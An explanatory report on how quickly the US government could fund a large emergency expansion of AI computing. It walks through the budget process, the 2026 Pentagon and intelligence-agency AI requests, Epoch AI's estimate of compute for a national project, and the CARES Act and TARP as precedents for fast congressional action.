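# How fast governments could fund an emergency expansion of AI

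## What it would take for a government to spend fast on AI

Governments fund AI research, military AI software and, more recently, the data centers, chips and power plants that the largest AI systems run on. Their share is small so far, and private companies pay for most AI computing. Four American firms alone planned about $740 billion in capital spending for 2026. Some officials and analysts think this would change in an emergency, such as a rival country pulling ahead or an AI system proving to have decisive military uses. A government might then want to increase its spending tenfold or a hundredfold within months.

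Whether a government can spend fast on AI depends partly on the laws, contracts and construction work required to get from a decision to a running machine, and partly on whether anyone will lend it the money.

### From a decision to a working data center

A government AI project goes through five stages. A proposal names a sum and a purpose. An appropriation is a law that lets a government body commit that sum for that purpose. An obligation is a binding commitment to pay, such as a signed contract or grant. An outlay is money actually paid out, often years after the appropriation. The last stage is delivery, when the data center is running. News reports use "spending" for any of the first four, so a headline figure is of little use unless readers know which stage the money has reached.

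The Genesis Mission, a White House program to apply AI to scientific research, shows the sequence on a small scale. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, with no defined budget (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). In March 2026 the Department of Energy invited applications for $293 million, due 28 April (Liu 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). By 22 July the program had made 278 awards, the largest for $60 million over three years, according to the magazine Eos. The program took eight months to go from the order to a substantial batch of obligations. Outlays will lag well behind, since the larger grants in the March call run for three years.

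Each stage of spending has its own cause of delay. Officials must first turn an intention into budget lines, and the American budget follows a yearly schedule. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, published its request for fiscal year 2027 in April 2026, more than five months before that year began on 1 October. A president who cannot wait can send Congress a supplemental request for money outside the yearly budget.

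Then Congress has to agree. When it misses the October deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that holds agencies near the previous year's level, so a program that had no money last year has no funding to extend. In fiscal 2025, the military operated under a continuing resolution for the full year for the first time in its history, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

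After the appropriation, officials still have to write a tender, compare the bids and sign a contract. They must also draw on the right account, because an American appropriation sets the purpose of the money as well as the amount. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, reports that the Pentagon buys most of its AI software for military commands from operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training and repairs, and that the 2026 war with Iran drained those accounts just as the president ordered faster adoption of AI. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells such software and would gain from the extra line of funding the article recommends, but the accounting problem is real. The law lets officials move some appropriated money to another use without new legislation, which is called reprogramming, but only within limits.

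Money that officials have already obligated is much safer. In November 2026, with a continuing resolution again in force, a deputy director of the Golden Dome missile defense program said its work was proceeding on fiscal 2026 money that had already been obligated, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). A government that expects an emergency therefore has a reason to obligate money early.

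Delivery times depend on builders and suppliers, and they vary widely. According to *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), a study for the research group Epoch AI, the company xAI built its Colossus computing cluster in just over four months, when 16 months would normally count as very fast, while power plants above three gigawatts have historically taken about five years. A government could get computing power soon after signing a contract by renting machines that companies already run. But this would take capacity from other customers, who would object because chips and electricity are scarce.

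### The debt ratio and fiscal space

A government can pay for an emergency program by raising taxes, cutting other spending or borrowing. Tax increases and spending cuts are slow and unpopular, so governments that need large sums quickly mostly borrow. Economists measure a government's debt burden by its debt ratio, which is its debt divided by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. A government that owes $900 billion in a country with a GDP of $1 trillion has a debt ratio of 90%. If it borrows another $10 billion for data centers, the ratio rises to 91%. If the economy then grows faster than the debt, the ratio falls even if the government repays nothing.

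Fiscal space is how much more a government can borrow before its borrowing cost rises sharply or lenders withdraw. It can't be measured directly, and two countries with the same debt ratio can have very different amounts, because lenders also consider the currency of the debt, the state's record and what the new money is for. A government can badly misjudge its own limit, as Britain's did in 2022, when bond prices fell sharply within days.

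### What the US government and the largest companies spend now

"Orders of magnitude more" means little without a starting point, and the starting points for AI lie very far apart.

The usual figure for civilian AI research comes from the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), which puts the president's fiscal 2026 request at $2.8 billion across the participating agencies. That figure is only a proposal, and it includes some military research because DARPA, the Pentagon's research arm, takes part. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $1.2 billion for AI at the Department of Energy, and Government Executive (2026) reported that the money would also support seven AI supercomputers.

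In July, the White House announced a larger sum, with contributions from more than 15 agencies, in *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Civilian AI spending has risen, but much of this is existing science money under a new heading. Kovac reported that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the $5 billion would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. The administration asked for $4.0 billion for the National Science Foundation in 2027, compared with the $8.8 billion that Liu gives for each of the two years before.

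The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) requests $58.5 billion for AI, including systems for joint command and control. Of this, $46.0 billion would go over several years to a "sovereign AI Arsenal". The rest includes $6.8 billion for putting AI into military platforms and office work, and $2.2 billion for research. According to the department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the Arsenal would consist of government-owned computing centers, some contractor-run capacity, regional centers beside the military commands, and small containerized units for use in the field. The government-owned centers would replace scattered clusters of chips bought piecemeal. Some reports give smaller figures from the same request. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*, gives $29.5 billion, and Defence Blog's *Defense-wide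 budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* covers only the part for buying equipment.

None of the $46.0 billion had become law by mid-November 2026. The administration had included it in a $350 billion package that depends on reconciliation, the procedure that lets certain budget bills pass the Senate by simple majority. House Republicans produced a framework in July with $60 billion for defense, and the House adopted the budget resolution for it by two votes. The Senate did not vote on a budget resolution before the November elections, which gave Democrats control of Congress from January (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill*). Senate Majority Leader John Thune called it an "open question" whether Republicans had the votes (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass massive defense bill*).

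The Senate Appropriations Committee meanwhile moved nearly $69 billion of the package into the ordinary yearly defense bill, including money for Golden Dome and F-35 fighters, according to its *Defense, 2027*. The committee's stated reason, which bears on any plan for a sudden surge, is that steady yearly increases bring progress and "one-time infusions of cash alone" do not.

The largest American public commitment to AI computing had spent seven months at the proposal stage. The reconciliation law that Trump signed in July 2025 contained $250 million to expand the AI work of Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defense arm, according to MeriTalk's *Reconciliation Package Pours Billions Into AI Cyber Programs*. The Arsenal request is 184 times that amount.

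Private spending is much larger than all of it. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The whole multi-year Arsenal would cover about three weeks of that combined total of about $740 billion. The companies' figures are worldwide and include warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing as well as AI.

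### Ten times what?

The Senate committee put its $1,072.7 billion defense bill at 3.22% of GDP, which implies an American GDP of about $33.3 trillion. On that basis, the same multiples give very different results.

| Starting point | Amount | Ten times, share of GDP | A hundred times, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI research, fiscal 2026 request | $2.8 billion | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| AI Arsenal, fiscal 2027 request (several years) | $46 billion | 1.4% | 14% |
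| Capital spending of the four companies, 2026 | $740 billion | 22% | 222% |

A hundredfold rise in a public budget of about $3 billion comes to 1% of GDP. That is less than a third of the Senate's defense bill, and if the Treasury borrowed all of it, the ratio of debt to GDP would rise by one percentage point a year. Faster procedures would not bring a tenfold rise in what the four companies spend down to that scale. It would take $7.4 trillion, nearly seven times the defense bill, and would add 22 points to the ratio in a single year if the government borrowed it.

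The multiples are also meaningless for a program that starts with no budget. Defence Blog points out that the Arsenal's budget line had no money in fiscal 2025 or 2026. For a program like that, share of GDP is the only useful measure of size.

### Epoch AI's estimate of a national project

In July 2025 Berg and Ho asked how large an AI system the United States could train if it spent on AI as it once did on the atomic bomb or the Moon landing. They defined a "national project" as one that the government starts, that pools private firms' computing resources, and that receives a similar share of GDP to those earlier projects.

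The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP at its peak, which would be about $122 billion a year in the 2025 economy. At the peak of the Apollo program, NASA's budget was about 0.8% of GDP, which would be $244 billion. Berg and Ho used the Apollo figure and assumed three years of spending at that level.

The next step converts dollars into computing. Their yardstick was Nvidia's H100 chip, which delivers about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar of its price. They assumed that 80% of the budget buys hardware and that each year's chips give 1.3 times as much computing per dollar as the last year's. Three yearly installments then buy as much as 1 + 1.3 + 1.3², or 3.99, installments at first-year prices. The machines run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of their theoretical speed, and a less precise number format doubles the rate. Multiplied out:

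0.8 × 3.99 × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

As a check, Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's American sales forward and assumed that a single project took most of the chips. This gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, lies between this and their lower estimate of 1.2 × 10²⁹. It is about 500 times the largest training run known at the time and roughly 10,000 times that of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model (the lower estimate is about 5,700 times GPT-4). An earlier Epoch AI report had expected computing on this scale only around 2030. Berg and Ho also judged that the project could find enough electricity, about 7.4 gigawatts.

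The engineering arithmetic behind the estimate is sound, but it assumes ample investment and political support, as Berg and Ho acknowledge, and securing these is the hard part for a government. They also leave out the rise in chip prices that such demand would cause, and the chance that the emergency would be a war over Taiwan, which would cut off the supply of chips.

The assumed funding is already late. To finish by the end of 2027, three yearly installments had to begin in 2025, but by late 2026 the largest request was for $46 billion and still awaited approval by Congress. If the first Apollo-sized installment came in 2027, the third would come in 2029. Cheaper chips would partly offset the delay, since on Epoch AI's own assumption a two-year wait buys about 1.7 times as much computing for the same dollars, but they would not recover the lost time, which matters for a project whose purpose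 is to be first.

The four companies' $740 billion in spending is already six times the Manhattan-sized budget and three times the Apollo-sized one, even if part of it has nothing to do with AI. In 2025, an American Apollo-sized program for AI looked like a way to outspend the industry. At 0.8% of today's higher GDP, it would cost about $267 billion, adding only about a third to what the four companies already spend. But a government, unlike any company, could still force AI developers to pool their computing power. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling alone would give the leading project four to five times the computing power of the largest existing one.

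### Who expects a state project, and who doubts it

The boldest forecast comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, under arrangements like those between the Pentagon and Boeing, and Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He thought the push would come from growing agreement among scientists and some frightening demonstration, such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure on its own.

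Aschenbrenner's argument relies on the spring of 2020, when Congress went within weeks from near indifference about Covid to appropriating more than 10% of GDP. His other precedent, the atomic bomb project, started more slowly. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000 (about $135,000 today). British officials concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored their report for months. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941, more than two years after the letter.

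The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress, and its first recommendation in November 2024 was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This is not a prediction that Congress will do so. Berg and Ho, who quote the recommendation, make no prediction either and allow that a national project may never happen.

Some doubters think a crash project would buy the wrong thing. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whom Liu cites, argues that the advantage will go to the country that spreads AI most widely through its economy, with skills and ties between universities and industry, rather than to whoever reaches one breakthrough first. Others accept that the state will want control of advanced AI but see no need for it to pay. The state could impose security rules on a company, or demand a say in its decisions, and let the shareholders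 pay for the data centers. Another objection is that by the time a demonstration frightens Congress enough to act, the methods and computing power may have spread too widely for one project to bring them together.

The record up to late 2026 favors the doubters on money and leaves the question of control open. Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027. A $46 billion request for government-owned AI computing, up from zero, is some evidence that it has begun to. But the request is about 0.14% of GDP, spread over several years, and Congress had not passed it.

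## The CARES Act of 2020 and how fast Congress can move

In March 2020, Congress took eight days to turn the Coronavirus Aid, Relief, and Economic Security (CARES) Act, worth about $2.2 trillion, from a bill into law. Aschenbrenner uses the act as the precedent for his forecast of trillions for AI. Leaders of both parties got it through that quickly by skipping most of the usual steps for a spending bill. The money then moved quickly because most of it went to people and firms that the government already had a way to pay.

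### The ordinary route of a spending bill

Under the US Constitution, no money can leave the Treasury without an appropriation. Each year the House and Senate Appropriations Committees divide the work among 12 subcommittees, each responsible for one bill. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023), written for Congress's own research staff, the Congressional Research Service (CRS), describes the steps. The president's request is due in early February. Subcommittees question officials about it, and in spring they usually begin to amend and vote on drafts. The full committee votes next, then each chamber, and both chambers must approve identical text before the president can sign. As of 2023, Congress had finished all its yearly bills on time for only four fiscal years since fiscal 1977, most recently fiscal 1997.

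The House majority can set special terms for debating each bill. The Senate majority can't, so a minority can filibuster, or block a bill by refusing to end debate. Ending debate takes a cloture vote, which needs 60 of the 100 senators, although the bill itself then needs only a simple majority. Opponents can force one cloture vote on whether to take up the bill and another on the bill itself. Each vote normally takes place two days after the cloture motion, and up to 30 more hours of debate can follow. A single determined opponent can therefore delay a bill with 60 supporters for about six days. The Senate can skip these steps and pass a bill overnight by unanimous consent, but only if no senator objects.

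The 60-vote threshold still stood in December 2026. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?* (Greene, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January, so most bills will need at least four Republican votes. *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026) notes that President Trump also keeps his veto until January 2029. It describes a bipartisan plan to cut debate after cloture from 30 hours to 12, but that change needs 67 votes. Reconciliation bills are still exempt from the 60-vote threshold, with strict limits on what they can contain.

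Congress has faster ways to approve urgent spending. Supplemental bills usually reach the floor without a vote in the Appropriations Committees, and agencies can commit the money as soon as the president signs the bill. Saturno and Lynch note that a continuing resolution can also include exceptions, known as anomalies, for particular programs. An urgent AI program could start that way.

### The emergency label

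Congress limits its own spending through yearly budget ceilings and, in some periods, through caps set by law. It can exempt money from both by labelling it an emergency requirement in the text of the bill. Aherne (2023), in *Budget Enforcement Rules*, explains that the labelled money may exceed the limits and does not reduce the room under them for other spending. Any senator can challenge the label, and keeping it then takes 60 votes. If the money would otherwise fall under caps set by law, the president must also designate it an emergency requirement.

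The rules for emergency spending set no limit on the amount and hardly restrict the purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions to the Fiscal Responsibility Act’s Discretionary Spending Limits*. Critics at the Cato Institute, which favors smaller government, argue that Congress uses the emergency label to pay for routine operations. Reason's *Congress Wastes Billions With Bogus Emergency Declaration* reports that lawmakers applied it to research equipment for the National Science Foundation. That use is close to AI, and Congress could plausibly apply the label to a supercomputer. The label only removes a budget limit, so Congress still has to pass the bill and the Treasury still has to borrow the money.

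### From 19 March to 27 March 2020

Congress passed two pandemic laws before the CARES Act. On 5 March the Senate approved an $8 billion supplemental bill for vaccines and public health. Senators first voted 81–15 to set aside Rand Paul's proposal to offset the cost by cancelling unspent money for international programs (Congressional Record, *Daily Digest*, 2020). A larger bill on sick leave, testing and food aid was introduced on 11 March. The House passed it 363–40 on 14 March and the Senate passed it 90–8 on 18 March, according to the Federal Bar Association (2020). Trump signed it the same day.

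On Thursday, 19 March, Senate Majority Leader Mitch McConnell introduced the CARES Act. The Senate formally referred it to the Finance Committee, but party leaders negotiated it with the Treasury. The next day the Senate took up H.R. 748, an unrelated health insurance tax bill that the House had already passed. The Constitution requires tax bills to start in the House, so Senate leaders planned to replace the contents of H.R. 748 with the CARES Act. Republicans filed a cloture motion that day, and the Senate worked through the weekend.

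On Sunday, 22 March, Republicans circulated a new version, and the first cloture vote failed, 47–47. According to Franco (2020) in *Washington Update*, five Republicans were in quarantine, and McConnell voted no so that the rules would let him bring the motion back. A second vote on Monday also failed, 49–46. The Congressional Record shows a new cloture motion that evening, with a vote due on Wednesday.

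That vote never took place, because the leaders reached a deal. On Wednesday, 25 March, they released a third version and the Senate withdrew the cloture motion by unanimous consent. Senators also agreed that the final bill and an amendment from Senator Ben Sasse would each need 60 votes. The amendment, which would have stopped the extra unemployment benefits from raising a person's total benefits above their former wages, failed 48–48. The bill then passed 96–0. No committee in either chamber met that day, according to the Congressional Record.

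The Democratic-majority House approved the bill by voice vote on Friday, 27 March, after sitting for less than five hours. Many members had rushed back to Washington because one Republican threatened to object, according to the Associated Press' *House passes $2.2T rescue package, rushes it to Trump* (2020). Trump signed the bill that day.

The 60-vote threshold delayed the bill by three days. Democrats, who held 47 Senate seats, used it to win changes and then helped pass the bill unanimously. A minority that wants a different version of a law will settle quickly when delay hurts its own voters, but one that opposes the law's whole purpose has no reason to.

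### How large the law was

The $2.2 trillion was about a tenth of US GDP in 2020, which was roughly $21.4 trillion. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) report *The Budgetary Effects of Laws Enacted in Response to the 2020 Coronavirus* (2020) estimates that the law would add less than that, $1.721 trillion, to the deficit over ten years. Most of the gap is $454 billion that the law gave the Treasury to back emergency lending by the Federal Reserve. CBO counts only the loss it expects on such lending, and it expected none. The Concord Coalition's *Preliminary CBO Score for CARES Act* explains that this backing was meant to support nearly $4 trillion in loans.

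| Law | Signed in 2020 | Main purposes | Added to the deficit | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First supplemental | 6 March | Vaccines, public health | $8 billion | 0.04% |
| Families First Act | 18 March | Sick leave, testing, Medicaid | $192 billion | 0.9% |
| CARES Act | 27 March | Households, firms, states, hospitals | $1,721 billion | 8.0% |
| Fourth law | 24 April | More small-business loans, hospitals | $483 billion | 2.3% |

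The four laws, passed within seven weeks, added $2.4 trillion to the deficit. Congress did not raise taxes or cut spending to offset this, so the Treasury borrowed nearly all of it, at a time when the Federal Reserve had to stabilize the market for Treasury debt.

A law of the same relative size as the CARES Act would be worth about $3.4 trillion in 2026, more than four times what the four largest American technology spenders planned to invest that year. Congress can therefore approve money on the scale of the whole AI industry within days. But only $326 billion of the CARES Act's cost passed through agency budgets, the accounts that would pay for chips and construction. The other four-fifths was tax relief and mandatory spending, such as unemployment benefits, which the government pays under rules written into law.

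### How fast the money left

The largest item for households was a payment of $1,200 per adult and $500 per child. Congress's tax staff estimated its cost at $292.4 billion (cited in Tax Notes' *JCT* (2020)). The first deposits reached bank accounts about two weeks after Trump signed the law. By 3 June, less than ten weeks after the signing, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had sent about 159 million payments worth $267 billion, more than nine-tenths of the estimated cost.

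Small-business loans moved even faster. Under the Paycheck Protection Program, private banks made loans that the government guaranteed and promised to forgive if the firm spent the money mainly on wages. The program opened on 3 April with $349 billion, which ran out on 16 April. Congress added $321 billion on 24 April. However, the early totals counted loan approvals, and the government spent its own money later, when it repaid the banks for forgiven loans.

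State governments also got money quickly. The law gave the Treasury 30 days to distribute a $150 billion relief fund, mostly by population, and most of it went out on time. Tribal governments waited longer, partly because of lawsuits over who qualified. Unemployment benefits arrived faster in some states than in others because each state had to adapt its own computer system, and some systems were decades old.

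The act's $17 billion program of loans to firms critical to national security resembled industrial policy, and it was much slower. The Treasury had to decide which firms qualified and negotiate terms with each. It announced its first large loan, $700 million to the trucking company YRC, in July, and ultimately lent less than a twentieth of the money.

### Why transfers move faster than purchases

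The fast programs all used channels that existed before the emergency. The IRS had bank details from tax returns. Banks knew their business customers and could check payroll records. The Treasury could calculate each state's share from population figures. In each case the government only had to determine who should get the money and how much, and then pay it.

Purchases take longer because someone has to specify the goods, find a supplier, agree a price and wait for delivery. The CARES Act put $16 billion into the national stockpile of medical supplies. On 8 April, twelve days after the Act became law, the health department signed a $489 million contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators. That is very quick for a contract of that size, but the last ventilators were not due until the end of August, even though the design already existed and the company had a factory it could convert.

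AI hardware would be harder to buy that quickly. Only a few firms design the leading chips and even fewer can manufacture them, so a sudden large government order would raise prices and displace other customers before it produced any extra chips. New data centers also need land, cooling equipment and a connection to the power grid, and even xAI's Colossus took four months to build.

The government could shorten the wait by making an AI program more like a transfer. It could rent computing power through cloud contracts that agencies already hold, or pay grants and tax credits to companies with data centers under construction. Money would leave the Treasury quickly, but much of it might reward companies for things they already planned to do. The small-business loans had this problem. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2022 that only 23 to 34% of the money went to workers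 who would otherwise have lost their jobs.

### What speed cost in fraud and error

In 2023 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration estimated that more than $200 billion in pandemic loans and grants had gone to potentially fraudulent applicants. That was at least 17% of the money in the agency's two main programs, including rounds funded by later laws. The agency disputed the method and put likely fraud at $36 billion. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body, estimated fraud in pandemic unemployment benefits at $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15% of the total.

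Both programs had let applicants vouch for themselves, and officials postponed many verification checks until after payment. The household payments had a much better record. By the GAO's count, the IRS had sent nearly $1.4 billion to dead people by the end of April 2020, well under 1% of the program's total. The IRS was paying people it already had records on, so it did not have to rely on new claims.

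A rushed AI program would have fewer recipients, so mass identity theft would be a smaller worry. The program would be more likely to lose money through inflated prices and payments for computing capacity that arrives late or sits idle. Auditors can find payments to dead people by comparing two lists, but they need engineers, and usually years, to judge whether a $10 billion cluster was worth its price.

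### The bank rescue of 2008

The Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) was an earlier test of how fast Congress could act. It is in some ways a closer match for AI than the CARES Act, because the money went to a few large, unpopular firms. On 20 September 2008 (21 September in ProPublica's list of the drafts), Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson sent Congress a three-page proposal requesting authority to spend up to $700 billion, about 4.7% of GDP, on mortgage-related assets from banks.

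The White House, both presidential nominees and the congressional leaders of both parties pressed members to pass the bill. The House still rejected it on 29 September, by 228 votes to 205, after constituents had flooded Congress with calls and emails against it. The main New York stock index then fell about 770 points in a day, according to PBS (2008).

Senate leaders then attached a revised text to another bill and added tax breaks, and the Senate passed it 74–25 on 1 October. *New Legislation Authorizing the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) Becomes Law* (Galano, 2008) reports that the House approved it 263–171 on 3 October and that President George W. Bush signed it immediately. The Los Angeles Times' *Approval of bailout comes amid signs* reports 58 new yes votes in the House. The process took 13 days, including the defeat, and the text grew from three pages to 451.

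Congress released the money in parts. The Treasury could use $250 billion at once and another $100 billion if the president asked, while the last $350 billion was subject to review by Congress. An AI emergency law might well do the same, since releasing money in parts lets hesitant members vote for a large total without giving up control of all of it.

The Treasury soon found that buying mortgage assets was too slow, because nobody could agree what they were worth. The Congressional Research Service's *The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act and Recent Financial Turmoil* describes how the final law had widened the definition of a troubled asset to cover almost any financial instrument that the Treasury judged necessary to buy. Officials used that freedom to buy shares in the banks directly instead. By 28 October, 25 days after the law, they had paid $115 billion to eight banks. As in 2020,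 the money that moved quickly went straight to known recipients.

### Would an AI emergency move Congress in the same way?

Voters could see the damage in both crises. Employers cut 159,000 jobs in September 2008, and almost 3.3 million Americans filed for unemployment benefits in a single week of March 2020. Stock prices fell by about a third in the five weeks before the CARES Act passed. Neither party controlled the whole government in either year, but party leaders agreed that doing nothing would be worse than acting. In 2008 their agreement was not enough, and it took a market crash to change the votes of ordinary members.

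Some AI emergencies would produce that kind of pressure. If an AI system shut down hospitals or the banking network, the harm would be visible within hours. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed $40 billion in emergency money with no votes against. That was about 0.4% of GDP, the same share as the Manhattan Project at its peak. Much of the first money after an AI attack would probably go to repairs and defense, and new computing would be a lower priority.

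A Chinese lead in AI would put less pressure on Congress to act quickly than the pandemic did. The evidence might consist of classified briefings and test results, which voters can't see and experts can dispute. No one would immediately lose a job or a hospital bed because of it. Members would have to approve hundreds of billions of dollars for some of the richest companies in the country, and they might refuse at first, as the House did when it voted down the bank bailout in 2008. A sharp fall in American technology shares could change their minds, but a Chinese advance might not cause one, and shares in American chipmakers could even rise if investors expected a government order.

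Mass unemployment caused by AI would be the AI emergency most like 2020, and Congress could send aid through the same channels it used then within weeks. But Congress would naturally respond by giving money to households. That spending would not expand computing and would compete with it for borrowed funds.

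## The 2026 requests for spy-agency AI chips and the Iran war

In May 2026 the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced AI chips for the American intelligence agencies. This is the closest real case of urgent public funding for AI in the United States, though the request was small, at about 0.03% of GDP. Congress had not publicly appropriated any of the money by early December, although it had passed the far larger CARES Act in eight days.

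The agencies were short of chips because they had not budgeted in earlier years for buildings that could house the newest ones, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a reprint of a New York Times report citing current and former officials. Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip needs liquid cooling and a very large power supply. Without the chip, the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies could not run the latest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. Analysts use such models to search large amounts of intelligence, for example to find intercepted messages that people have overlooked.

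The White House let the NSA keep using an Anthropic model, even though the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain threat during a dispute over terms of use. Anthropic's newest model at the time, Mythos, could also run on the previous generation of chips.

Congress still had to appropriate the $9 billion. The administration began moving $800 million from other programs to get some computing capacity sooner.

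### Reprogramming and its limits

Officials call such a move reprogramming. Strictly, a reprogramming moves money within one budget account and a transfer moves it between accounts, though the Pentagon uses "reprogramming action" for both (McGarry 2020, *DOD Transfer and Reprogramming Authorities*). Transfers are harder because a law must specifically permit them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer and Reprogramming of Appropriations*.

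Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which covers national defense, lets the Director of National Intelligence move funds between intelligence programs with the approval of the White House budget office. The new use must have a higher priority, and it must either meet an emergent need or make the agencies' work more effective or efficient. In any one year, the director can take less than $150 million from a single department or agency, and less than 5% of its intelligence funding. The director can't end an acquisition program this way and must notify Congress of the transfer.

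Under the $150 million cap, the administration would have needed money from at least six departments or agencies to raise the $800 million. But the cap no longer applies if the head of the department losing the money agrees, so a president whose cabinet cooperates can go well beyond it.

The Pentagon has similar rules for the rest of its budget. It can move money only for "unforeseen military requirements" and never for something Congress has refused to fund. Congress also sets a yearly ceiling, which was $6 billion in 2020. The department's own regulations require advance approval from congressional committees for larger moves, but McGarry reports that the department does not consider this requirement legally binding. In 2019 and 2020 it moved $6.3 billion in three steps to build barriers on the Mexican border without asking the committees. Departments usually ask first because lawmakers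 can punish them in the next year's budget if they don't.

In the chip case, officials could move about one dollar immediately for every eleven that had to wait for Congress. Reprogramming creates no new money, so the amount depends on how much can be taken from other programs. The immediate share could be larger in a bigger emergency. In fiscal 2008, during the surge of troops into Iraq, the Pentagon's reprogramming totaled $48.9 billion, about 0.3% of GDP, although that includes bookkeeping changes that didn't affect what the money was for. A president could use reprogramming to sign the first contracts and reserve a place in the queue for chips. But the whole 2020 ceiling would cover only about an eighth of the $46 billion that the Pentagon wants for its AI Arsenal.

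AI programs can also lose money this way. In the summer of 2026 the Pentagon notified Congress of a plan to move $4.3 billion, partly out of weapon and technology programs, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon seeks to shift $4.3B*. Most of the money would go to Army personnel and operations.

### Why the chips would come late even with the money

The agencies would have faced a significant delay even if Congress had approved the $9 billion immediately. They run most of their classified AI on networks operated by Amazon Web Services. The data centers for these networks are physically separate from commercial ones and have stricter security, so a company cannot quickly convert an ordinary data center for classified work. Amazon had announced a $50 billion upgrade of its government cloud the year before, more than five times the White House request, but the shortage persisted.

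Renting machines that companies already run is the fastest way for a government to get computing power, but it mostly doesn't work for classified tasks. The agencies could have done some tasks on unclassified networks, which use commercial data centers, but former intelligence officials warned that this might expose secrets.

Unfinished contract negotiations were another obstacle, and an emergency appropriation would not have settled them. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon did not cover the NSA, so the agency could not use OpenAI's models on the new chips without a separate deal. Anthropic was still finalizing its own classified contract, with a clause to keep its model from being used on Americans' data.

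### The $87.6 billion request

The obvious way to pay for the chips was the supplemental request the administration was already preparing for the Iran war. The United States and Israel began their strikes on 28 February 2026. By 19 March the Pentagon had asked the White House for $200 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Pentagon seeks $200 billion in additional funds for the Iran war* (2026). The White House sent Congress a request for less than half that amount 97 days later.

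Members of Congress did not cause that part of the delay. They had pressed for the request for months because they expected to pass it faster than the ordinary defense budget, according to Breaking Defense's *White House sends $87.6B supplemental to Congress, with $67B for defense* (2026). The Pentagon's acting comptroller wanted a full assessment of the war's cost first. The head of the Navy warned that he would have to start changing training and exercises around July if no money came.

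The Office of Management and Budget's *Letter to the Honorable Mike Johnson* (2026), dated 24 June, requested $87.6 billion, or 0.26% of GDP. The Pentagon would get $67.1 billion. The rest included $11.1 billion for farmers, $1.4 billion to fight Ebola in Central Africa, $1 billion for Penn Station in New York and $600 million for federal buildings, half of it for elevator work. *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, estimated that most of the money was unrelated to the Iran war. CSIS had to guess at much of the Pentagon's share because the administration gave only ten lines for it.

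The request came at a bad time. On 23 June the Senate voted for the first time to halt military action against Iran, according to WTOP News' *Senate for first time approves a war powers resolution* (2026). A war powers resolution directs the president to stop fighting that Congress has not authorized. The next day Trump attacked Republican senators over the vote at a private lunch, and his budget office sent the request a few hours later, according to ABC News' *White House asks Congress for $87.6B for Iran war* (2026).

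Senator Patty Murray, the leading Democrat on the Appropriations Committee, refused to "rubberstamp" money for a war that Congress had not approved. She also said the Pentagon had more than $100 billion unspent from the 2025 reconciliation law. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee, that law gave the Pentagon $156.2 billion, so by Murray's figure almost two-thirds remained after nearly a year. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Supplemental Budget Request* (2026) reports that several House members asked for more detail at a closed hearing on 1 July.

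### Was the chip money in the request?

No public document shows where the $9 billion went. The budget office's letter does not mention AI chips, and the administration offered to explain its classified items only in private. The money was most likely in a $12.1 billion line for "other classified programs" at the Pentagon. CSIS assumed that about $1 billion of this was for the war and the rest was for secret equipment and intelligence work, which would leave enough for the chips. The budget office also asked Congress to authorize spending on intelligence activities, so the package probably contained some intelligence money.

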